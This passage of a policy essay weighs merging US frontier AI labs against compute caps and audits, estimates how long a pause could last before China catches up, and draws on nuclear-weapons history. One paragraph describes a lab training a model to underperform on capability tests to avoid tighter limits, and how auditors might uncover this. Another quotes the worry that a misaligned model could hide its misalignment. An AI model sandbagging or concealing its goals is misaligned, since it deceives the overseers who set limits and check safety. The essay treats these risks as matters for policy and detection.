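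The most flexible option is for the government to cap each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, as estimated by outside assessors. The AI Futures Project gives a cap of about 1% per month as an example. It bases this on an assumed 75% chance of AI takeover at full speed and about 40% under a well-run American system that stays ahead of China. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month for a year and a half, the chance that at least one caused a takeover would be 42%. US aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The assumed figures are illustrative, but they reflect the group's view that substantial danger would remain if the United States slowed down alone.

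A risk limit would let a company advance when it had good evidence of safety, and would give every company a reason to use slower but safer methods. But it would depend on the assessors' judgment, and a government could use it to punish a company it disliked. A compute limit would apply equally to all companies, and auditors could more easily prove that a company had broken it.

### How auditors would check compliance

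An auditor inside a company can see far more than a foreign government can learn from power use and satellite images. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes what the auditor would check. The company would log every job run on its chips, with details such as the user, chip type and hours taken, and convert the hours into a common unit because chips differ in computing power. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs by whether they contributed to more capable models. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them.

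In Larsen and Dean's example of a disclosure, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 19% for customers and 4% for other research. Most of the rest is idle or runs filters against misuse. They propose capping capability research at 15% of compute, which would cut this company's compute for that research by more than three quarters. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to arrange something more durable, such as an agreement with China.

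Companies could get around a simple limit on research. A lab could sell computing power to an outside firm, have that firm generate training data, and then buy the data, and the chips would count as serving a customer. It could also train new models on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would have labs agree to do neither. If the penalties were harsh enough, employee interviews and whistleblower protections might be sufficient to enforce this, though the group would prefer auditors with the same access as employees.

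A lab might also train a model to do badly on capability tests so that the government would not tighten the limits. Auditors could look for this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities. AI systems could do much of the auditing, and the company could wipe their memory afterwards, which would make its trade secrets safer than they would be with human auditors.

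### What China would gain

Kokotajlo expects an American slowdown to help China catch up only a little, because so much Chinese progress depends on American progress. Chinese companies can see which American products work and copy the approach. Like Harris and Harris, he thinks Chinese spies have penetrated the American labs, which would give China the labs' research. Chinese developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. If American models improved more slowly, China would gain less from all three methods.

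His colleagues roughly estimate the American lead at four to eight months, but think China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely, because China would have to make more of the discoveries itself. If China got too close, the government could loosen the limits. The group also thinks a slowdown could eventually lengthen the American lead, if the labs used the time to secure their models before those models became much more powerful.

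These are arguments for slowing down, so they would also apply to a merged project. But the form of the slowdown makes some difference to China, because labs that spend most of their compute on customers would keep selling the models that Chinese developers learn from, while a government project could stop selling them.

Kokotajlo now wishes that *AI 2040* had shown the United States regulating its own companies before seeking a deal with China. Many Americans already want strict rules whatever other countries do, and he thinks starting early would be better than waiting for a treaty.

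### What one lab can do by itself

Anthropic showed in 2026 how far a company was willing to slow down without a rule requiring it. It paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two security incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. There had been no incident before this second delay, which was meant to improve alignment and the security of the company's model weights.

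*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a six-week pause in pretraining is "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to alignment and related projects. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

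The AI Futures Project's forecasters estimate that delaying the training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though they think this figure is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is so small because Anthropic's research continued during the delay.

Waiting periods do better. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model of AI progress. The table combines its results with those of Lifland and of Larsen and Dean.

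| Measure | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic postpones one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research |
| 15% cap on compute for capability research | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

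A waiting period gains less time than one might expect because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The exact figures all come from one group's model or rough estimates, and another model might give quite different ones. But the ranking is plausible, because a cap on compute limits something every experiment needs.

Critics wanted Anthropic to do much more. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compared the company to a driver who slows from 90 to 85 kilometers per hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

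The six-week delay may still have been worthwhile if it made the next model safer. But it is weak evidence for leaving it to the companies to slow the frontier, and it doesn't favor a merger over a rule, since either could bind Anthropic's competitors.

### Public shares in the labs

Sanders's bill would create a public fund that would hold half the stock of the largest AI companies and give Americans dividends, voting rights and board seats. Trump said that taking stakes would make the public "a partnership in this revolution". The Cato Institute estimates that his administration already holds stakes in about 20 companies, including the chipmaker Intel.

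Lichtenberg reports that Altman had privately suggested a government stake to administration officials well before Sanders announced the bill. In April, OpenAI had also proposed a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share in AI-driven growth. Altman later talked to Sanders about the two plans. A company might reasonably prefer a public shareholder to strict regulation, especially if it needs money. OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, and a government that bought shares might end up funding the AI race.

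Sanders's bill would come closest to giving the public control over the pace of AI development. A fund with large voting stakes in every leading lab could press all their boards to slow down together, and it would gain little when one lab took customers from another. But a slowdown could reduce the fund's dividends to the public, and voters might be less willing to support a pause that cost them money every year. The same is true of any plan that pays the public out of AI profits.

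Palantir's Alex Karp warned other executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the labs. He blamed companies that boast of replacing workers with AI and urged them to be more disciplined. He was worried about the political backlash, which could lead to public ownership without anyone deciding how fast AI should develop.

Sacks's warning about a fusion of companies and government is a stronger objection to a merger than to a compute limit, because a merger would let officials direct the most powerful AI themselves, while a published limit that applied to every company would give them much less discretion. But soft nationalization can produce the same fusion if officials make private demands of particular companies. A government has considerable power to make such demands if it can withdraw a company's best models without following clear rules.

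### What a merger could still add

A supporter of a merger could reply that rules leave the labs' incentives unchanged. Every lab would still profit from getting ahead, so it would look for work that the rules did not count as capability research. The AI Futures Project concedes that a lab could prepare for a pause by generating training data in advance, and that its engineers could keep finding more efficient ways to run models. A merged project would have no American competitor to beat and, if the state owned it, no shareholders to satisfy. But it would still need auditors, because its managers might also have reasons to hide what they were doing.

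Companies would also lobby over every definition, percentage and exception. The AI Futures Project expects them to press risk assessors to call their models safe, and admits that an institution that can resist this pressure is hard to build. A merged project might be better at lobbying, because it could tell Congress that it was the country's only frontier lab. Separate companies have reasons to report each other's cheating, and the AI Futures Project lists representatives of competing companies among possible auditors.

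The strongest argument for a merger is that rules leave each lab ready to race again. Suppose a legal limit had made the company in Larsen and Dean's example cut capability research from 64% of its compute to 5%. If Congress repealed the limit, the company could return to 64%, almost 13 times as much research compute, perhaps within days. It would expect its competitors to do the same, so even a cautious company would hurry. A merged project could move its chips back just as quickly, but its own leadership would have to order it, and no American rival could force the decision.

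The AI Futures Project accepts that American rules would work only for a limited time, because China would eventually catch up. A merger would have the same problem and would be much harder to undo. The government could tighten, loosen or replace a compute limit without reorganizing the companies, but once it had combined five companies' staff, models and data centers, it could not easily turn them back into competitors.

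That is a good reason to try rules first. If they failed, the government would at least know where the labs' chips were and what they were doing, which it would need to know for a merger anyway. But a merger would probably take months to organize. If the rules broke down late in an intelligence explosion, the labs might finish the race before the government could combine them.

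## How much time a merger would buy

A merger could lengthen a pause by removing the leader's American rivals and by giving the leader their chips, which it could use to get further ahead of China before pausing. As of late 2026, the best Chinese models are about as close behind the leader as its American competitors are. Removing those competitors would therefore add little time by itself, and most of the extra time would have to come from the chips.

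### The gap to China

Outsiders can't test the models that Chinese labs keep private, but they can test the open-weight models that several Chinese developers publish. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before an open-weight model a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

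The gap depends on when models are released. It was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. A government that planned a pause around one of these figures could easily be wrong by a month.

Other measures give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI finds that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026 on its capabilities index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the best open-weight model at hacking in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind.

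These figures are for open models, which are only a proxy for Chinese models. In July 2026, an expert in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* thought Kimi K3 was probably both the best open-weight model and the most capable Chinese one, so the proxy was reasonable then. The proxy would be misleading if a Chinese lab kept a better model private.

Less evidence is available about the gaps between American labs. Amodei says they are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Mozilla, the four highest-ranked models on the Artificial Analysis index on September 1 were closed and the next four were open. A lab without a model in the top four was therefore no closer to the leader than the best open-weight developer. If a leader's closest American and Chinese rivals are both three months behind, the leader can pause for three months whether or not it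 merges with the American one.

### Why the gap inside the labs may be different

The length of a pause depends on the models that labs have internally, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Suppose an American lab tests a new model for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese lab releases a comparable model three months later after testing it for only one month. The public gap would be three months, but the internal gap would be six. If the Chinese lab held its model back for longer than the American lab, the internal gap would be smaller than the public one.

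The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on public tests, but by eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide to general ability.

Theft would reduce the internal gap, perhaps by a lot if Harris and Harris are right about Chinese spying. Copying also makes the gap hard to interpret, because a Chinese lab that trains on an American model's answers can match that model's score without being able to make the next advance as quickly as the American lab.

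Three months is at the low end of a range that extends to about ten months. The project would know its own capabilities better than outsiders do, but it would still have to guess at China's.

### How much compute the labs would bring

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much compute each of the five largest American developers used at the end of 2025. It gives the estimates in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated computing power.

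| Developer | Compute, in millions of H100 equivalents | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 |

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together had about 4.5 million, 2.6 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. All five labs together had 3.5 times as much as OpenAI. The increase would be larger for Anthropic, which makes the model that leads Raschka's comparison. A merger of three labs would have 3.8 times Anthropic's compute, and a merger of five would have 5.2 times.

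The ranges are wide, particularly for Google DeepMind and Meta, whose parent companies also use AI chips for advertising and other products. The shares have also changed since 2025. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, and that OpenAI's spending is growing more slowly, tripling each year. Anthropic now rents a whole data center from SpaceX, so it would gain less from a merger than the 2025 figures suggest.

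Merging the labs would not automatically give the project all these chips. Cloud companies own nearly all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Unless the project took over the labs' rental contracts, the cloud companies could rent the same chips to someone else.

A merged project could also look for chips outside the labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute. Their share was 38% if, as in Epoch AI's reference estimate, about 16 million H100 equivalents were running at the end of 2025. The merged project in *AI 2027* has 50%, so a real project would need chips from other companies to match it.

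How the project used its chips would matter as much as how many it had. OpenAI devoted about half of its 2025 compute spending to research and development, the equivalent of roughly 900,000 H100s. If the three largest labs merged and kept serving customers at the same rate, they would have about 2.6 times OpenAI's research compute. If they stopped serving customers, they would have five times OpenAI's research compute, but somebody would have to replace the revenue.

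### An illustration

As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose the closest Chinese project is three months behind the American leader and both advance at the same speed, defined as one month of progress per month. Suppose also that a project's speed is proportional to the square root of its compute, so quadrupling its compute doubles its speed. A merger then multiplies the leader's compute by 2.5, a little less than combining OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would have done at the end of 2025.

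The merged project's pace is 2.5^0.5, or about 1.58, times the Chinese project's. In a year at full pace, it makes 12 × 1.58 ≈ 19 months of progress, while the Chinese project makes 12. The lead grows from three months to 3 + 19 − 12 = 10 months.

If the project then stops completely, China catches up in about 10 months. If it moves 80% of its compute to alignment instead, the remaining 20% is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 times what the leader had before the merger. This gives a pace of 0.5^0.5, or about 0.71. China then gains about 0.29 months on the project every month and catches up in 10 ÷ 0.29, or about 34 months.

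Without a merger, the leading US lab could stop development for three months before China caught up. If it instead moved 80% of its own compute to alignment, it would progress at 0.45 times its normal pace, and China would catch up in just over five months.

If the merger alarms China into going 30% faster from the start, the Chinese project makes 15.6 months of progress during the year and ends it 3 + 19 − 15.6 = 6.4 months behind, measured at its old speed. A full stop can then last 6.4 ÷ 1.3, or about 5 months, before China catches up. With the 80% shift, China gains 1.3 − 0.71 = 0.59 months every month and catches up in about 11 months.

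China's response would therefore halve the time gained from a full stop and cut the time gained from a slowdown by two thirds. The slowdown loses more because its effect depends on the difference between the US and Chinese speeds, which are fairly similar. When China's pace rises from 1 to 1.3, it closes the gap with a slowed US project twice as fast.

Nobody knows the right exponent, but the guesses Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours about an 80/20 compute limit provide a rough check. A lab that now spends half its compute on research would keep 40% of its research compute under that limit. His lower guess, that progress would slow by 25%, implies an exponent of about 0.3, and his higher guess of 50% implies about 0.75. The table shows the number of months before China catches up for these two exponents and for the square root.

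| Exponent | Full stop | 80% shift | Full stop, China 30% faster | 80% shift, China 30% faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 7 | 36 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 34 | 5 | 11 |
| 0.75 | 15 | 37 | 9 | 16 |

The length of a full stop depends heavily on the exponent on compute. The length of the 80% shift barely depends on it unless China speeds up, because two effects cancel out. When compute matters more, the project builds a longer lead in the first year, but it also slows down more when it moves chips away from capability research.

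If the exponent is 0.3 and China is faster, the merger shortens the possible pause. After a year of work, the project could stop for only two and a half months, whereas the leading lab could have stopped for three months before the merger.

Marsh's version of Plan B calls for a lead of at least a year. Under the square-root assumption, the merged project would need about 15 months at full pace to build that lead if China didn't respond, and almost four years if China went 30% faster.

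### A lead built by going faster

In this example, the merger allows a longer full stop only because the project first spends a year accelerating. If the project stopped on its first day, China would catch up in three months, just as it would if the labs stopped without merging.

Acceleration would bring the first dangerous model sooner. Suppose models become dangerous at the level the merged project reaches at the end of its year, in month 12. Without a merger, the American leader would reach that level in month 19 and China in month 22. The merger would therefore bring the first dangerous model seven months earlier, without delaying China's. In exchange, the American project would have 10 months to study a dangerous model before China had one, instead of three.

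That exchange could be worthwhile. Hadshar and Davidson think a pause is most useful between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work is particularly valuable and AI first threatens human survival. Researchers could then test their methods on the models they were worried about and use those models as assistants. A month of safety work then might well be worth several months now.

But the acceleration would also give security staff seven fewer months to prepare for a model worth stealing, and the people designing tests and oversight would lose the same amount of time. The project would also have to recognize when to stop while moving 58% faster than any lab had before. If it noticed the danger two months late, it would already have gone too far by more than three months of progress at the previous pace.

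A further weakness of the 34-month option is that the project never stops, so its models improve by another 24 months' worth of progress before China catches up. If they were already dangerous when the shift began, they would become far more dangerous. The 80% shift suits a project whose models are still some way from the dangerous level, or one whose alignment work is keeping up with its models.

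A cautious government could skip the acceleration and move 80% of the pooled compute to alignment immediately. China would then catch up in about 10 months, compared with five if the leader did the same alone. During those months, the merged project would have 2.5 times as much compute for alignment. The gain in time is much smaller than 34 months, but the project wouldn't have to accelerate first.

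### What the example leaves out

The merged project in the example works at full speed from its first day. A real one would have to decide whose models to keep, whose managers to put in charge and which experiments to cancel. Suppose it ran at half the leader's old pace for six months while it made these decisions, then at 1.58 times that old pace for the next six. Its lead after a year would be 3.5 months, barely more than it started with.

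The labs' chips are also not fully interchangeable, because each type needs its own software. OpenAI mainly uses Nvidia chips. Amazon's Trainium chips account for roughly half of Anthropic's power capacity, and Google's own chips make up about three quarters of the computing power Google owns. The project could rewrite its training programs to run on every type, which would take engineers away from research, or it could give different types different jobs. Either way, the gain from combining the chips would at first be less than the square root of 2.5.

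Some researchers might also leave, either because they don't want to work for the government or a former competitor, or because they can't get a security clearance. If departures and bureaucracy made the project a fifth less productive, its pace would be 1.26 times the leader's pace before the merger, and its lead after a year would be about six months. If the project were 37% less productive, it would be no faster than the leader had been on its own with less than half the chips.

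Pooling the labs' research could also speed up progress at first and slow it later. Each lab has unpublished methods, and combining them could give the project a quick gain that compute alone would not. The labs could also stop repeating each other's experiments. Over a longer period, though, fewer groups would be trying approaches independently, and if the project chose the wrong one, no American rival would be there to show that another worked.

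Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025. At that rate, OpenAI would get as many chips from eight months of ordinary growth as from merging with Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The example assumes that the project keeps its advantage over China, so its fleet has to grow as fast as China's. If private investors withdrew and the government did not replace their money, a rival that tripled its compute every year would cancel out the merger's 2.5-fold increase in 10 months.

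A pause could last longer if China relies partly on copying American work, because China would slow down once it had nothing new to copy. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to close a lead of four to eight months, which implies that it would progress about half as fast without new work to copy. If half of China's pace depends on the American project's pace, China makes 1.29 months of progress per month during the year of acceleration, and the lead grows only to 6.5 months. When the project stops, China slows to half speed and takes 13 months to catch up. Without a merger, a three-month lead would last six months. On these assumptions the merger adds seven months, as it did in the original example, but China also has much more capable models when the pause begins.

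### If the project were simply slow

Some readers who replied to Hadshar and Davidson's essay thought centralization would slow AI down even if nobody ordered a pause. A lab's speed depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data, failed training runs and which research to fund. When several companies compete, the best-run one sets the pace, and a single project would probably not be run as well as that company. One of the essay's authors tentatively agreed that a merger was more likely to slow progress than to speed it up, but was unsure how much the merged project's additional compute would matter.

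One reader compared merging the labs to what happened in fusion power, where many groups were trying different designs in the 1960s and progress slowed after the money went to a single approach. Another replied that fusion was probably held up by the lack of better magnets and materials, and that this difficulty led to centralization. The comparison is weak evidence at best, because AI companies already know a method that works and the project would inherit it.

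A slowdown caused by inefficiency would help if China were far behind or had also agreed to slow down. Otherwise, it would use up the lead without producing any safety work. If inefficiency cut the merged project's pace to 0.7, China would close a three-month gap in 10 months, about the same as after the 80% shift. But with the shift, the project would spend those months using twice the leader's former compute on alignment.

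Bad management would probably slow alignment research along with everything else. It could also delay the most capable models much less than it delayed the project, because China would take the lead. If China depends on copying for half its progress, a slow American project would slow China too, and China would need about 20 months to catch up instead of 10. But the government could get the same delay by limiting compute, while keeping the labs' alignment teams working well.

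### What the time is worth

The example gives the project a lot of compute for alignment as well as time. At the end of 2025, 80% of the three largest labs' compute was 3.6 million H100 equivalents, about twice OpenAI's total. The project could use this to train the same model in several ways and compare the results, or to train deceptive models and see whether its tests caught the deception. It could also run many more copies of its AI researchers and have separate AIs check everything they did.

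Another rough calculation shows how much compute might add. Suppose the leader now gives 5% of its compute to alignment, and alignment research also speeds up with the square root of its compute. A leader that stopped alone could use 20 times as much compute for alignment and work about 4.5 times as fast, so a three-month stop would produce a little over a year of progress at the present rate. The merged project could use 50 times as much compute as the leader now gives to alignment and work about seven times as fast, so its 10-month stop would produce almost six years of progress.

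An exponent of 0.5 is probably too optimistic for alignment. Much of alignment research is working out what to test and whether to believe the answer, and more chips help little with either. If the exponent were 0.2, the same 10 months would produce less than two years of progress. AIs could do some of the thinking, but people would have to check their conclusions until they could trust the AIs.

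Kokotajlo thinks even six years might not be enough. When 80,000 Hours asked him why the problem could not be solved in a few months, he said a misaligned model might know that it was misaligned and hide this until it no longer had to. Developers can usually find a fault, fix it and test again, but they can't do this with a failure that becomes visible only when it is too late to correct.

Kokotajlo also expects delays to add up. Developers may change methods several times on the way to superintelligence, with several training runs for each method, and they may have to stop more than once and start again with a different design. Safe methods may also need more compute than unsafe ones, which would make training runs longer. He thinks an aligned superintelligence is probably impossible to build at maximum speed, however clever the researchers are.

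He also argued more simply that "most things take more than three months." He thinks the work will probably take more than a year, and he would expect even a decade to be too short if humans did it alone. His hope depends on AI researchers that are as good as human ones and actually aligned. A billion of them, thinking at 100 times human speed, might plausibly solve the problem in a few years.

By this standard, the leader's three months alone would be almost useless, and the merged project's 10 months would not be enough either. Thirty-four months could be enough, but only if the project had AIs it could trust to do research from the start. Otherwise it would have to use part of the time to make them trustworthy, with humans doing much of that work at human speed. It would also need to save some of its lead for the end, so that any AIs that took over the research had time to work carefully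 before China caught up.

A short pause could still be useful, despite Kokotajlo's doubts. Ten months might be long enough to discover that a particular model was lying, as the researchers do in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, or to produce evidence that persuaded China to stop as well. *AI 2040* allows the pause to continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment, whereas a merged project acting alone has to resume development when its rival catches up, whether or not its researchers have finished.

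## Whether a government would stop its own project

Even if a merged project's lead over China gave it time to pause, someone would still have to order the pause. A merger would make a government more able to pause frontier research, but might also make it less willing to do so.

Suppose the leading lab, left alone, had a 50% chance of using its whole three-month lead for a pause. Its expected pause would be 1.5 months. A merged project with a 10-month lead would match that if it had a 15% chance of stopping. If China responded to the merger by speeding up, so that the project could stop for only five months, the project would need a 30% chance. Both thresholds are fairly low. But a project that never stopped would make things worse, because the year of acceleration that built its lead would also bring the first dangerous model several months earlier.

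### Why a government might keep going

A president who had asked Congress for money to beat China could hardly choose to let China catch up. Hadshar and Davidson point out in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* that this could make a pause less likely even if the merger had lengthened the American lead. A pause would give up some or all of that lead, which would be the project's main achievement.

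A comfortable lead could also make a pause seem unnecessary. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the United States is more likely than China to take loss of control seriously. But he guesses that the United States is less likely to want a deal, because the leading country tends to think the situation is fine and that it should keep going.

Many organizations and politicians would come to depend on the project and have reasons to oppose a shutdown. Cloud companies would rent it chips, utilities would build power plants for it, and members of Congress would value the construction jobs in their districts. They would have less reason to oppose a move from capability research to alignment, since the project would pay for the same chips and electricity either way. The armed forces would be harder to satisfy, because commanders who had used one generation of models for hacking or planning would want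 the next.

A president could also expect more blame than credit for pausing. If a president paused the project and China took the lead, everyone would know who had made the decision. If the pause prevented a catastrophe, nobody could prove it, and critics could say the danger had never been real. A president who kept going and lost control of the AI would deserve far more blame, but might think losing control was unlikely or expect it to happen under a successor.

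The people with the authority to stop the project might gain the most from continuing it. Kokotajlo argues that almost everyone, including soldiers and the labs' employees, should fear a race to superintelligence. He calls the president and the chief executives "the hardest case", because they might hope to control the superintelligence themselves.

### Why a government might stop more readily than a company

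A company that pauses may lose customers to its competitors, and its investors may replace the managers who ordered the pause. A state-owned project could pay its researchers from taxes and wouldn't have to sell a new model to cover the cost of the last one. This advantage would shrink if the project sold access to its models, and it would mostly disappear under Harris and Harris's plan, where private investors pay for capability research.

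A government is also responsible for everyone its project might harm. A lab's shareholders would get much of the profit from a risky training run but suffer only a tiny part of the damage if it killed millions of people, so a risk that looks acceptable to them could be terrible for the country. The government would also have intelligence agencies that could tell it if China was further behind than it seemed.

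Officials would probably find it harder to stop their own project than to act against a company, as the Trump administration did against Anthropic in June 2026. To stop its own project, the government would have to overrule people it had appointed and admit to a danger it had helped create. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear program after the Second World War, had a similar conflict of interest because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought it put too much emphasis on promotion, and in 1974 Congress gave the regulatory work to a separate agency.

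### The Manhattan Project after Germany

American scientists pushed for the atomic bomb mainly because they feared that Germany would build one first. In late 1944, an American intelligence mission found evidence in Strasbourg that Germany had no large bomb project. The finding removed the original reason for hurrying more than seven months before the first bomb test.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, left that December. A contributor to The New York Review of Books who had discussed the decision with him knew of no other scientist who quit for this reason. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat explained why others stayed. Most often, they wanted to see whether their calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the first test. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others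 agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how it would be used.

An AI project would employ people with all of these motives. Researchers who had spent a year preparing a training run would want to see the result, and could easily persuade themselves that a debate about safety would be better informed once they had it.

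The bomb's purpose had also changed, at least for Leslie Groves, the general in charge. Rotblat recalled him saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. Rotblat published this four decades later and did not vouch for the exact words. But if Groves meant it, the news about Germany gave him no reason to stop.

In June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) said that fear of Germany had been the compelling reason to build the bomb so fast, and suggested demonstrating it in a desert or on a barren island. The scientists expected officials to argue that Congress and the public would want a return on so much money. They replied that the United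 States had not used its large stocks of poison gas, and that polls showed the public would disapprove of using them.

Even so, they did not ask the government to stop making bombs. If an arms race was inevitable, they wanted to delay it so that the United States could increase its head start. On July 17, the day after the first test, Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945). The petition said that Germany's defeat had averted the danger of an atomic attack, but it asked only for conditions on the bomb's use against Japan.

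These appeals had no visible effect. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Secretary of War Henry Stimson may never have seen the Franck Report. The committee that advised Stimson had already recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

Hardly anyone asked the government to end the project, and the country was still at war with Japan, so this case is weak evidence about whether officials would have listened. It is better evidence that a project can lose its original purpose and continue with another, which could also happen to an AI project founded to slow development.

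### The hydrogen bomb

In 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission consulted its senior scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, and they advised against a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", with hundreds of times the power of existing bombs. Several prominent American scientists and politicians wanted the program after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August.

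The General Advisory Committee (1949), with one member absent, unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, even though its members thought a concerted effort would probably produce one within five years. Six members wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted to invite other nations to join in a pledge not to build it. The six argued that if the Soviets used a hydrogen bomb, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its atomic bombs as with hydrogen bombs.

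The commission was divided. That November, its chairman, David Lilienthal, sent President Truman the commissioners' advice in *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949). Three commissioners opposed developing the weapon. The other two wanted to try secret diplomacy with Moscow and develop the weapon if that failed. One of them, Gordon Dean, warned that renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. Henry Smyth, one of the three opponents, observed that a "no" would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

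The military wanted the hydrogen bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets alone to have it, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books, and Truman found their paper persuasive. On January 31, 1950, he met Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defense for seven minutes. He asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They all nodded, and he said that the United States had no choice.

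A president who asked the same question about China and superintelligence in late 2026 would probably get the same answer, because the best Chinese models are close to the best American ones.

Truman (1950) announced in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* that work on the bomb would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy. The program therefore had a stopping condition from the beginning, but the United States could not meet it without the Soviet Union, and the two countries never agreed on a plan.

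The government's commitment then grew. Secretary of State Dean Acheson had already removed from the advice to Truman a paragraph that would have left the decision on development for later. In March, Truman gave hydrogen bomb research the highest priority, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* (2009). His *Statement by the President Regarding a Request for Supplemental Appropriations* (1950) asked Congress in July for $260 million, mainly for new plants. Technical success created more demand, and a memo from the early 1950s, published by the U.S. State Department, reports that the Joint Chiefs were writing a more detailed requirement because of "recent thermonuclear progress".

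The United States probably had time to wait before developing a hydrogen bomb. The physicist Herbert York later compared American and Soviet tests and concluded that even if the Americans had done nothing until the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test, they would have had time to match it. The essay accepts York's technical argument but holds that any president who had stayed out of the race would have suffered severe political damage once the Soviets seemed to have broken through. This precedent is a reason to doubt that a government would use its lead to slow down, since fear of blame would have made waiting hard even though the American lead was large enough.

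A ban on hydrogen bomb tests might have been Truman's best option, but nobody offered it to him. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could be sure that its bomb worked without testing it. American aircraft had just detected a Soviet atomic test from outside Soviet territory, so the United States could have checked compliance without inspectors. Fermi and Rabi had proposed something similar, but there is no record that anyone asked them to develop the idea. Rabi later regretted that he and the other advisers had left the lobbying to their opponents. A president may therefore be more willing to stop a project if somebody has already worked out how to do it.

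### Two programs that ended

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969, 26 years after it began. He renounced biological warfare, limited research to defense and told the military to destroy its stocks. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep some offensive capability, but Nixon's defense secretary did not support them. Nixon said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". An epidemic could spread to American troops, and the United States could already deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons.

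Nixon ended the US biological weapons program without waiting for the Soviet Union to end its own. The Soviets signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded their program. This did little harm to the United States, because it still had nuclear weapons. The harm might be much greater if the United States halted its AI project and China went on to build superintelligence.

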